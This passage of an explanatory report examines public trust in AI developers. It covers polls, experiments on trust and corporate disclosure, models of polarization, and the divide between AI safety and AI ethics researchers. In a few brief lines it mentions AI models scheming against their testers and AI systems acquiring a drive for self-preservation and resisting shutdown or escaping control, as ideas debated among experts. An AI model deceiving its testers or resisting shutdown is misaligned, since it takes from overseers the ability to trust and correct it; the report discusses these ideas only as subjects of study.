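| Gallup, 4–11 May 2026 | Businesses, to use AI responsibly | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | The leaders of AI companies | 24% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | The US government, to regulate AI effectively | 25% |
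| Pew, 2025, reported by The Washington Times | The United States, to regulate AI well | 44% |
| YouGov, 13–16 February 2026 | AI itself | 35% (at least "a fair amount") |

The pollsters in the first three rows asked about different groups of people, so their figures can't be read as a steady fall in trust between February and September. Gallup's question about businesses covers a bank that uses AI to detect fraud, but a question about leaders of AI companies doesn't cover that bank's chief executive. Comparing results from the same pollster is safer, and those results show less change. Pew's figure for companies was 32% in August 2024 and 33% in February 2026. Gallup's fell from 31% to 27% between 2025 and 2026, though among adults under 30 it fell from 30% to 20%.

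Distrust was also more intense in Quinnipiac's poll, where 45% said they had no trust at all in the leaders, than in Pew's, where 21% had no confidence at all in the companies. People may think worse of executives than of firms. The gap may also have arisen because Quinnipiac polled after a month of alarming news about AI agents, or because it offered four answers instead of Pew's five. Separating these explanations would require asking the same people both questions.

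Roser (2026) compares five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and shows that adding a middle answer can greatly change a result. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said more good. In May, Gallup also offered the answer that it did equal amounts of each. More than half chose that answer, and only 9% said more good. Roser found more negative answers than positive ones in every survey, so the direction of opinion is much better established than any one percentage.

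The press has sometimes reported that only 17% of Americans "trust" AI. This number appears to come from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which found that 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* also found that 17% expected a positive effect over the next decade. Neither question was about trust, since a radiographer might believe everything a developer says about its new scanner and still expect to lose her job because of it.

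Americans have even less confidence in the government as a regulator than in the companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026. Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans, a reversal since 2024, so some of these answers may reflect who is in the White House. The gap between 25% for "the U.S. government" and 44% for "the U.S." may have a similar cause, though the answer options may also have differed. People who doubt the government still want rules. Nearly two-thirds told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 86% told Quinnipiac that they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

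People trust scientists much more. In October 2024, 76% of Americans told Pew that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. A scientist's employer and rank may matter as well as expertise. SSRS's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026) reports that people surveyed in February had significantly more confidence in the career scientists at federal health agencies than in those agencies' leaders. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found in a survey about AI that Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. None of these surveys establishes how people regard a scientist employed by a developer, who is the person most likely to be explaining an AI safety test.

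### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, reported a study of trust. He and his colleagues asked 103 students to rate how strongly each of 45 invented news items about a nuclear power station near their homes would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as a cover-up, had a much larger effect than good news, such as careful training of staff. The only good news with a substantial effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the station and have legal authority to shut it down.

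Slovic suggested several reasons. Bad news tends to be about a definite event, while good news is often just that nothing happened. People also find sources of bad news more credible. And those who distrust an organisation avoid the contact with it that might change their minds.

Some of this asymmetry is justified. Suppose a careful operator has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 10% chance. An accident is ten times as likely if the operator is careless, but a year without one is only 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 times as likely if the operator is careful. It takes about 24 accident-free years to cancel the effect of a single accident (1.1²⁴ ≈ 10), so a listener who trusted the operator as much as before after two or three would be making a mistake. Rebuilding trust is even harder for AI developers because they replace their models every few months, and an accident-free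 year with an old model is weak evidence about the next one.

Later studies qualified Slovic's result. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, and bad news again affected trust more than good news did. But people who already had firm views tended to interpret events in line with them, and the stronger effect of bad news was clearest among undecided people. White and Eiser (2005) found that the asymmetry also depended on how specific the information was and how risky people thought the technology was. Slovic had often compared a concrete failure with a general good practice, which made it harder for good news to have as large an effect. In all these studies, people predicted or reported their own reactions to hypothetical events, and none of the studies followed an organisation's reputation over time.

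Developers are probably more convincing when they report specific, checkable good news than when they state their commitment to safety. Any new result is likely to persuade mainly people who have not made up their minds.

### How much of the discount companies have earned

Doctors can read a clinical trial for themselves, so they should depend less on its source than most people do. *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the source still affected them. The researchers sent 503 American internal medicine specialists short summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. They randomly varied each trial's quality (high, medium or low) and its funding disclosure. The summary named either a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research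 agency, as the funder, or it mentioned no funder.

The doctors recognised good trials. Their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a high-quality trial as after a medium-quality one. But the odds were about half as high (odds ratio 0.52) if a drug company had paid for the trial as if the NIH had. If half the doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH trial, about a third would do so after an identical trial paid for by a company.

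Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down company-funded trials by similar amounts whether the trials were good or bad. He and his colleagues found this worrying, and thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a commentary on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s website, sided with the doctors. It also mentions that the doctors knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding. Some may have exaggerated their scepticism because they knew what the researchers were looking for.

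Evidence from medical research supports the sceptics. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their own results less often. The usual checks on a study's quality did not explain the difference, and the company-funded studies did better on one of them, whether patients and doctors were kept from knowing who was receiving which treatment.

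So a doctor who read only the methods would have missed the problem. A company can choose a weak rival treatment for comparison and then run the trial flawlessly, or it can leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Good methods don't rule out either of these, so there is good reason to discount a company's good trials as well as its bad ones.

The 27% gives a rough idea of how large the discount should be. Suppose that half of all new drugs work, and that independent trials are favourable for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Half of all independent trials will then be favourable. If company trials are 27% more likely to be favourable, 63.5% of them will be. The result would be the same if 27% of company trials were certain to be favourable and the rest were as reliable as independent trials. In that case, company trials would be favourable for 85% of the drugs that work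 and 42% of those that don't. A favourable company trial would have a likelihood ratio of about 2, compared with 4 for an independent trial, so a doctor who gave a drug a 50% chance of working should raise that to 67% instead of 80%.

That amounts to halving the odds, which is close to the discount the doctors applied. The match depends on invented accuracy rates, and willingness to prescribe is not the same as belief. The right discount would also be smaller if companies are good at picking drugs that work, since some of their extra successes would be real. But the doctors' discount was still reasonable in size, and they did not disregard the trials.

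It is harder to say how far this applies to safety. A developer's claim that its model is safe is more like a claim about a drug's harms than a claim that the drug works, and the evidence on claims about harms is poor. The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research* reported that company-funded studies seemed to describe harms no differently from other studies. But the Cochrane reviewers had only four papers on this question, and their estimate was compatible with company-funded studies being anywhere from a third less likely to almost three times as likely to report reassuring results about harms.

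No similar review exists for AI. Baur, Soskolne and Bero (2019), in *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained*, list features that make a conflict of interest more serious, including the value of the interest and how much discretion and accountability the person has. AI developers have large sums at stake and can often decide for themselves which tests to run and which results to release. Drug companies, by contrast, usually have to register their trials in advance and submit data to a regulator. On those grounds, a developer's favourable result about its own model probably deserves a bigger discount than a drug company's result about its own drug, but nobody has measured how much bigger.

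### Denial, apology and early disclosure

An organisation accused of wrongdoing can apologise or deny it, and experimenters have compared the two responses. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed people a video of a job interview with an accountant whose previous employer had accused her of filing an incorrect tax return. Depending on the version, she was accused of not knowing the rules or of breaking them deliberately, and she either apologised or denied it. An apology restored more trust when the accusation was incompetence, while a denial restored more when it was dishonesty. People seem to think that someone who makes a mistake can learn from it, but they take even one deliberate lie as evidence of bad character.

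*Silence Speaks Volumes* (2007), a later paper by the same group, also tested refusing to comment. Refusing left people less trusting than apologising did after an accusation of incompetence, and less trusting than denying did after an accusation of dishonesty.

These results show which replies help the accused, not which ones inform the listener. If denial is the best reply to a charge of lying, guilty and innocent companies will both tend to deny it, so listeners learn little from a denial. The main restraint on false denials is the risk of exposure. Kim and colleagues found that when evidence of guilt later appeared, people who had denied an accusation did worse than those who had apologised. A developer that keeps its records private faces less of this risk, so its denials deserve less weight.

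Companies can also announce bad news about themselves before anyone else does, which lawyers and public-relations advisers call stealing thunder. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that people rated an organisation as more credible when it disclosed its own crisis than when someone else did. People who found the organisation more credible also tended to think the crisis less severe. It is reasonable to find such a company more credible, because one that volunteers bad news once may do so again. It is much less clear why the crisis should seem less severe, since a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to a thousand people did the same damage whoever announced it.

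Timing affects how strongly a disclosure indicates a company's honesty. If a newspaper already has the story, honest and secretive companies will both publish, so publishing is hardly any evidence of honesty.

### Reassurance, warning and silence

Developers can reasonably complain that whatever they do draws suspicion. If they say their models are safe, people discount this as self-interested. If they warn that AI is dangerous, many people discount that as marketing, as the attacks on Anthropic's motives showed. If they say nothing, people suspect they are hiding something.

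All three suspicions can be justified to some extent, but they can't all be reasons to become more worried. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that the company will do one of three things:

| What the company does | Probability if the model is dangerous | Probability if it is safe | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the model is safe | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
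| Warns about the model | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Says nothing | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.33 |

The probabilities are invented, but each column must add up to 1. If warnings and silence are both more likely when the model is dangerous, reassurance has to be less likely, so a reassuring statement should make the reader slightly less worried. Someone who becomes more worried whatever the company does is making a mistake.

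A reader who ignores a company's warnings, reassurances and silence alike must believe, to be consistent, that each is as likely when the model is safe as when it is dangerous. That is a strong claim about the company, and people who make it should have some evidence, such as a record of warnings about models that turned out to be harmless.

The impression that AI companies are disbelieved whether they warn or reassure is partly an illusion, because different people discount different claims. An investor who calls Anthropic's warnings a sales pitch may find its reassurances credible. Companies are also making two separate claims, one about the whole technology ("advanced AI could be catastrophic") and one about a single product ("our model is safe"). A listener can sensibly discount both, because a company that benefits from being known as the careful maker of a dangerous technology has an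 interest in people believing both.

People are also less suspicious of silence than developers fear, at least when nobody draws attention to it. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Jin, Luca and Martin, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing to a second player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more for a higher guess, and the second for a more accurate one. The first players mostly reported high numbers and hid low ones, but the guessers did not lower their guesses enough when they heard nothing. A developer can therefore benefit from leaving a test out of a report if no journalist asks about it. This differs from the accountant's refusal to comment, where everyone had just heard the accusation.

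### Admissions against interest

Listeners give weight to people who argue against their own interests. In 1966 Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had people read arguments about how much power courts should have. A convicted criminal was very persuasive when he argued that courts should have more power, but he persuaded hardly anyone that they should have less. American courts apply a similar idea. They normally exclude second-hand reports of what an absent person said, but can make an exception if the statement was so damaging to that person's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if it was true.

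An AI developer's most informative admission would be a specific fault in a product it currently sells, disclosed when nobody else was about to find out. A vague warning about the future does the company little harm, and admitting a fault in a discontinued model loses it no sales. Some faults are even flattering, since a model must be clever to scheme against its testers, but a chatbot that gives wrong doses for children's medicine just looks unreliable.

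An admission is strong evidence only for what the company admits. Salespeople know that conceding a small flaw can make the rest of a pitch more believable. If a developer reports an unflattering result about loneliness, readers have good reason to believe that result and some reason to think the developer publishes bad news, but not much reason to believe an unrelated claim that its next model can't help anyone make a weapon.

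A costly act can also make a reassurance more believable, provided that it would cost the company much more if the reassurance were false. A promise to compensate customers for damage meets this condition, whereas advertising a safety programme costs careful and careless companies the same. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of damage if it is safe and a 20% chance if it is not, and that promising full compensation would bring in $10 million of extra profit before any payouts. The expected cost of the promise is $1 million for a safe model and $20 million for an unsafe one. A company that knew its model was unsafe would expect to lose money by making the promise, so the promise is some evidence that the model is safe. The evidence is weaker if the company might have misjudged its model or might expect to go bankrupt before paying.

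A promise of compensation can't support a company's claim that its AI won't cause a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage. Slovic's students responded strongly to a different arrangement, a citizens' board that could shut down the power station. A company that gives outsiders the power to halt its AI model will take a heavy loss if they find the model dangerous, but that loss comes before a disaster, when the company can still afford it.

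## How distrust turns disagreement into lasting camps

People discount what a company says about its own products because the company has something to sell. They may also discount what a person says simply because they disagree with that person. A man who thinks AI is harmless may consider a worried researcher a poor judge and give little weight to her experiments, and she may treat his evidence the same way. People who do this can end up in camps whose members share a view on AI risk and discount evidence from anyone who holds a different one.

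### A model of honest people who stop listening

In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) showed that camps can form even if nobody lies, selects evidence or has a conflict of interest. Their example was a dispute among doctors about Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. In the early 1990s Allen Steere, who had first identified the disease, began to worry that doctors were diagnosing it too often, and angry patients sent him death threats. Most doctors think "chronic Lyme" is a mixture of after-effects and other illnesses, and that long courses of antibiotics don't help. A minority think the infection persists and that the antibiotics work. Both groups want to relieve their patients' suffering, and they read the same articles. But the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority suspect them of serving industry.

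The model has the same set-up as the tobacco model, which O'Connor and Weatherall also helped to build, but without the propagandist. Scientists again try to find out whether treatment B is better than treatment A, which it is, and everyone sees every result. But here a scientist is not sure a colleague's result is real, and she trusts it less the further his credence is from hers.

Bayes' rule in its usual form assumes that the evidence is certain. For uncertain evidence, O'Connor and Weatherall use a rule devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, called Jeffrey conditionalisation. The listener works out what she would believe if the result were real and what she would believe if it were not, and takes a weighted average:

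new credence in H = P(H|E) × Q + P(H|not E) × (1 − Q)

Here H is the claim that B is better, E is the result she heard about, and Q is how likely she thinks it is that the result is real. Q depends on how much the two people disagree:

Q = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

In this formula, d is the gap between their credences and P(E) is how likely she thought the result was before she heard it. The distrust multiplier, m, sets how quickly trust falls as the gap grows. If m is 0, or if the two people agree exactly, Q is 1 and she accepts the result in full. Once d × m reaches 1, Q is no higher than P(E), so she learns nothing from his report.

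Substituting the second formula into the first shows that the listener moves a fraction 1 − d × m of the distance Bayes' rule would have taken her.

Suppose that B works either 60% or 40% of the time. A listener with a credence of 0.30 that B is better hears of six successes in ten from a colleague at 0.80. The result has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, so with full trust she would move to 0.49. The gap between them is 0.5, and the effect of distrust is as follows:

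| Distrust multiplier m | d × m | Share of the full move she makes | Her new credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 0.30 |

Her colleague trusts his own result completely, so he moves from 0.80 to 0.90. If m is 2, she stays where she was and the gap widens to 0.60, further past the point where his results can influence her. If m is 1.5, she still learns from him, but slowly. If he kept reporting six successes in ten, she would need six reports to pass 0.5, compared with two if she trusted him fully.

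O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 scientists. Without distrust, every group eventually agreed, usually on the truth. With distrust, half the runs across all the settings they tried ended in stable camps. In those runs, some scientists were more than 99% sure that B was better, while the rest preferred A and had stopped listening to them. Another 40% of runs ended with everyone right and 10% with everyone wrong. These shares depend on which settings the researchers chose. Higher values of m produced more camps and left more people with the false belief. When m was 1, nobody ever ignored anyone completely, and groups always agreed eventually but took two to three times as long.

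The listener mistakenly uses her own opinion twice, first to set her starting credence and then to doubt anyone whose evidence might change it. Her rule sounds reasonable because people who have been wrong before are more likely to be wrong again. A reader who discounts a paid tester's report is in a better position, because she can find out about the payment without having any opinion on whether the software works.

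Distrust always does damage in this model because everyone in it is honest. O'Connor and Weatherall point out that when a source is biased, as the tobacco industry's research committee was, a group does better if its members can learn to ignore it. The model is therefore a reason not to judge a source's reliability by whether one agrees with it, but it is not a reason to believe every source.

In a harsher version of the model, people treat a distant opponent's evidence as a reason to believe the opposite. If m were 3, the credence of the listener in the example would fall from 0.30 to about 0.27 after hearing a result that favoured B. This version produced camps slightly more often. It is probably less realistic, because Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found that none made people believe the false claim more strongly.

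### How unrelated beliefs come to cluster

People who disagree about one subject often disagree about others with no obvious connection to it. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, extended the model to explain this. They gave each scientist two unrelated questions and made trust depend on the answers to both. They measured the gap between two scientists as the straight-line distance between them on a graph with one credence on each axis.

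Suppose two people both put the probability that chatbots make lonely people lonelier at 0.5, but their probabilities that AI could escape human control differ by 0.6. If they judged each other only on the chatbot question, each would fully accept the other's research on it. If they judge each other on both questions and m is 1.5, then d × m is 0.9. Each then changes their belief about chatbots only a tenth as much in response to the other's chatbot research, even though they already agreed on that question.

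When the simulated scientists judged each other on both questions together, their two beliefs became more closely correlated than when they judged each other on one question at a time. Scientists who agreed on both questions learned from each other, and their beliefs converged. The two beliefs were unrelated in content, and which answers went together varied by chance from run to run. Very high distrust split the scientists into four camps, one for each combination of answers.

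Weatherall and O'Connor also ran a version in which half the scientists started out certain of one answer to the first question and the other half started out certain of the opposite. The first question can then stand for a fixed identity, such as political party membership. A new issue could therefore divide people by party even if neither party's principles implied anything about it.

The outcome depends on how people choose whom to trust. Weatherall and O'Connor note that if people judged each other by the belief on which they agreed most closely, considering more subjects would give them more reasons to listen to each other. A critic focused on extinction risk and one focused on present harms would then have a reason to read each other's work if both thought that companies should not police themselves.

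Weatherall and O'Connor call this "how possibly" modelling, because it shows how little it takes to produce clusters without establishing what produced any actual one. Marks and colleagues (2019) measured one ingredient experimentally, finding that people were less willing to trust someone with a good record at a non-political task if that person did not share their political views. But the modellers chose the values of m in both papers rather than estimating them from real people, so the model can't predict how much of the argument over AI comes from distrust.

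### The division among critics

In universities, "AI safety" often refers only to research on keeping powerful systems under control, not to preventing serious harm from AI in general. "AI ethics" refers to research on fairness, accountability and the harms of systems already in use. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces AI safety partly to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about existential risk long before ChatGPT. AI ethics gained strength when algorithms used by companies and governments caused visible, documented damage. Many people in both fields never criticise a developer in public, but extinction-risk critics draw mostly on AI safety research and present-harm critics mostly on AI ethics.

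Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, report that ethics researchers see talk of catastrophe as a distraction from present harms, while engineers object that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to guide changes to a model. The fields also understand alignment differently. Safety researchers mostly ask how to make a system pursue the goals it is given, while ethics researchers ask who chose those goals and whose interests they serve.

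Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four ways in which the fields can treat each other. In radical confrontation, researchers try to discredit the other field. In disengagement, they don't engage with its arguments. In compartmentalised coexistence, they share conferences and committees but carry on with separate work. In critical bridging, they set out what they disagree about and collaborate where they can. An AI model scored 3,536 papers, about half from each field, with these results:

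| How the paper treated the other field | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 32 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, though the rates were only 1.48% and 0.34%. Some ethics papers argued, for example, that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works much better than it does. Safety papers mentioned ethics more often than ethics papers mentioned safety, but usually in passing.

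Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring can't detect a refusal. Somebody who writes about making an image classifier more robust may simply have no reason to mention the ethics of AI. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the two fields dislike each other, though it is good evidence that they have little contact.

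The scoring is also uncertain. When the two researchers checked 272 of the papers, they at first agreed only moderately with the AI model's scores. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so part of the improvement may have come from those explanations influencing their judgment.

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Just 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Yet they classified 51% of authors with at least two papers as "mixed", because those authors' work contained key terms from both fields. The fields are therefore less separate than they appear from co-authorship alone, although using a few key terms from both is weak evidence of having worked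 in both. Researchers in any subject also tend to write with fellow specialists, whether or not they distrust researchers outside their specialty.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields both study how to explain a model's decisions, how badly chosen benchmarks mislead people, and how weak the rules on AI are. The fields overlap most directly on the question of which values an AI system should follow. About a third of both the confrontational and the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. Some bridging papers used safety techniques to answer ethical questions. Confrontational papers objected to this, for instance by questioning whether anyone can combine people's conflicting values into one target for a machine.

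### Is AI a tool or an agent?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics, and found two clusters of opinion. People in the first tended to see AI as a tool that humans can control. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a badly behaved one, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second saw AI as an agent that might escape control. They expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

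These clusters look like the ones in the extended model, but they have a simpler explanation. If AI will never have goals of its own, it has no reason to resist being switched off, so someone who believes the first claim has good grounds for believing the second. The beliefs in the model had no such connection. Field's survey included one statement less closely connected to the rest, that some AI systems may deserve moral concern for their own sake. Fifty-seven per cent of respondents agreed with it. Complete camps would have divided over this statement too, but respondents' answers to it had little to do with their views on the others.

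Field also found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with safety research. Only 21% of the sample knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

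Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but people who are already worried about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. The correlations are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, and explains about 5% of the variation in that view. Participants also read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about AI or other new technologies, and their opinions hardly changed. However, a few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether knowledge matters, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

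About one in ten people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common each cluster is among experts in general, but it is better evidence that the clusters exist.

### Facts, forecasts or values?

Whether evidence could settle a disagreement depends partly on what kind of disagreement it is. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview show about science and technology, said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. AI models broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for conflicting premises. The researchers concentrated on root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers resolved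 all the others.

| What the two sides disagreed about | Extinction | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 38% |
| What will happen | 26% | 48% |
| What is true now | 19% | 8% |
| What is desirable | 11% | 7% |

Disagreements over definitions made up the small remainder. Yann LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligent system. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

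Arguments about AI companions relied more on values. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes them, said they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her results, but he thought contact with other people was better. A larger study could not settle that disagreement. A third of the disagreements about companionship were about values, but the sample was too small to show that this share was higher than expected given how often the guests mentioned values.

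Many apparent opponents held compatible views. When one conclusion was optimistic and the other pessimistic, the two were incompatible in 82% of pairs about extinction, but in only 37% of pairs about jobs and 26% of pairs about relationships. For example, someone can consistently believe that chatbots comfort lonely people and that a society full of chatbots would be worse off.

The method's obvious weakness is that people often leave their values unstated. The AI models had to infer 42.5% of the premises about what is desirable, and they may have missed others. Koçak and colleagues reply that a separate project, in which opposing experts worked together for months, also traced the disagreement about extinction mainly to forecasts and beliefs about causes. Still, guests on a technical podcast may talk about mechanisms more than most people do. The study also compared optimists with pessimists,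 so it provides little evidence about the division among critics. A present-harm critic could accept every forecast made by an extinction-risk critic and still think today's victims should come first.

Even if the disagreement is mostly about forecasts, it might not shrink as events prove some of them wrong. O'Connor and Weatherall's model shows why: evidence reduces disagreement only if people accept it from each other. A person who has stopped trusting the other camp can dismiss its test results without examining them. Koçak and colleagues worry that arguments about forecasts and causes could become conflicts of identity, which would be much harder to resolve.

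### Do the two parties use the same science?

In American politics, opponents often cite different evidence. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang examined documents published between 1995 and 2021 by congressional committees and 121 left- or right-leaning think tanks. Only 5% to 6% of the scientific papers cited in these documents were cited by both sides. If party had made no difference to which papers were cited, the figure would have been 12% to 13%. The expected figure is low because many papers were cited only once, so both sides could not have cited them.

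The two sides also cited different research when they wrote about the same policy. In one example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank each published a document on the minimum wage. Together the documents cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both. The left-leaning document cited research on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, and the right-leaning one cited research on how it affects employment. Even if every study was sound, a legislator who read only one document would have learned about only one of these effects.

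Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that shared citations were especially rare in computer science, at 20% to 25% of the expected rate, compared with about half in economics. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes Congress will work from a common body of evidence on AI. However, the documents they studied date from before ChatGPT, and most computer science has nothing to do with AI safety.

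Low overlap isn't evidence of distrust either, because staff may never have come across the papers the other side cited, or may have been answering a different question. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, everybody sees all the evidence and some people discount it, but in Washington much of the evidence may never reach the other side, for example when a company shares only the findings that suit it.

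### Is the American public dividing by party?

So far, Republicans and Democrats seem about equally worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. Politicians' views on AI do not always follow party lines either. Donald Trump and Ted Cruz, for example, disagree even though both are Republicans.

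The parties differ more about who should be in charge. Another Pew survey in 2025 found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI well, compared with 36% of Democrats. The reversal since 2024 suggests that some people were probably judging the president, so the gap is weak evidence that the parties disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, published after the backlash against Jacob Coxon's warning, found 86% support for independent safety standards, so most people in both parties probably supported them. If Republicans made up 30% of the people polled, at least 53% of them must have said yes, even if everyone else did too. The same calculation applies to Democrats. But these polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether the parties moved closer together or further apart during September. To measure that, a pollster would have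 to ask the same question before and after and compare the gaps between the parties.

Political spending groups could still turn AI into a party issue. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, was the idea of two former members of Congress, one from each party, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its political arm in February 2026. Both networks have separate branches to support Democrats and Republicans. This suggests that neither wants the issue to belong to one party, since each needs votes from both parties.

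Voters may still learn very little about AI from this spending. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. One of the group's branches ran advertisements attacking his former employer, the software company Palantir, for its work with immigration enforcement. A voter could turn against Bores because of these advertisements without hearing any argument about his law. Such advertisements can affect who writes the rules on AI even if they change nobody's estimate of the danger. But if voters come to associate one view of AI with a party they dislike, they could begin to discount the evidence for that view, as in the extended model.

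The best-known voices disagree much more than most people who have thought about the subject. Field notes that Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun has put it below 1%. The median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. In Field's own survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Fewer than 1% of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified contained open attacks on the other field. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, members of the public who read about extinction kept worrying about immediate harms, so ordinary readers don't have to join either group of critics.

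People may still disagree about AI within each party, since about half of each party did not say they were more concerned than excited. Many people may have no firm opinion.

In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, people without firm opinions matter a great deal because they can still learn from both camps. If m is 1.5, two people with credences of 0.95 and 0.05 ignore each other's evidence. Someone at 0.5 responds to evidence from either of them, moving about a third as far as they would if they fully trusted it.

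## Vivid anecdotes: why single cases come to stand for the whole

People without a firm opinion can learn from both camps, but much of the evidence about AI reaches them as single cases, such as a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian or a chatbot that recognised a child's illness. A vivid anecdote is a detailed account of one such case, used as evidence about how common or serious something is. Experiments suggest that people forget figures faster than stories, so a story may later affect their beliefs more than a figure does, even if they weighed both sensibly at first.

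### Why stories outlast statistics

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, tested this with 984 people. They described three invented products, each with some positive and some negative reviews, and asked how likely a randomly chosen review was to be positive. Without any other information, the right answer was 50%.

Participants then read a statistic about one product, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another product, they read a story that said whether one randomly selected review was positive or negative and described the customer's experience in six or seven sentences. In one story, a customer named Justin complained of stale fish, sushi rolls that fell apart and a rude waiter. Participants received no further information about the third product. They gave their estimates immediately and again a day later.

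| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in belief immediately | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average change remaining a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Correctly recalled the type of information and whether it was positive or negative | 27% | 61% |

After publication, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024) gave the loss over the day as 73% for statistics and 32% for stories.

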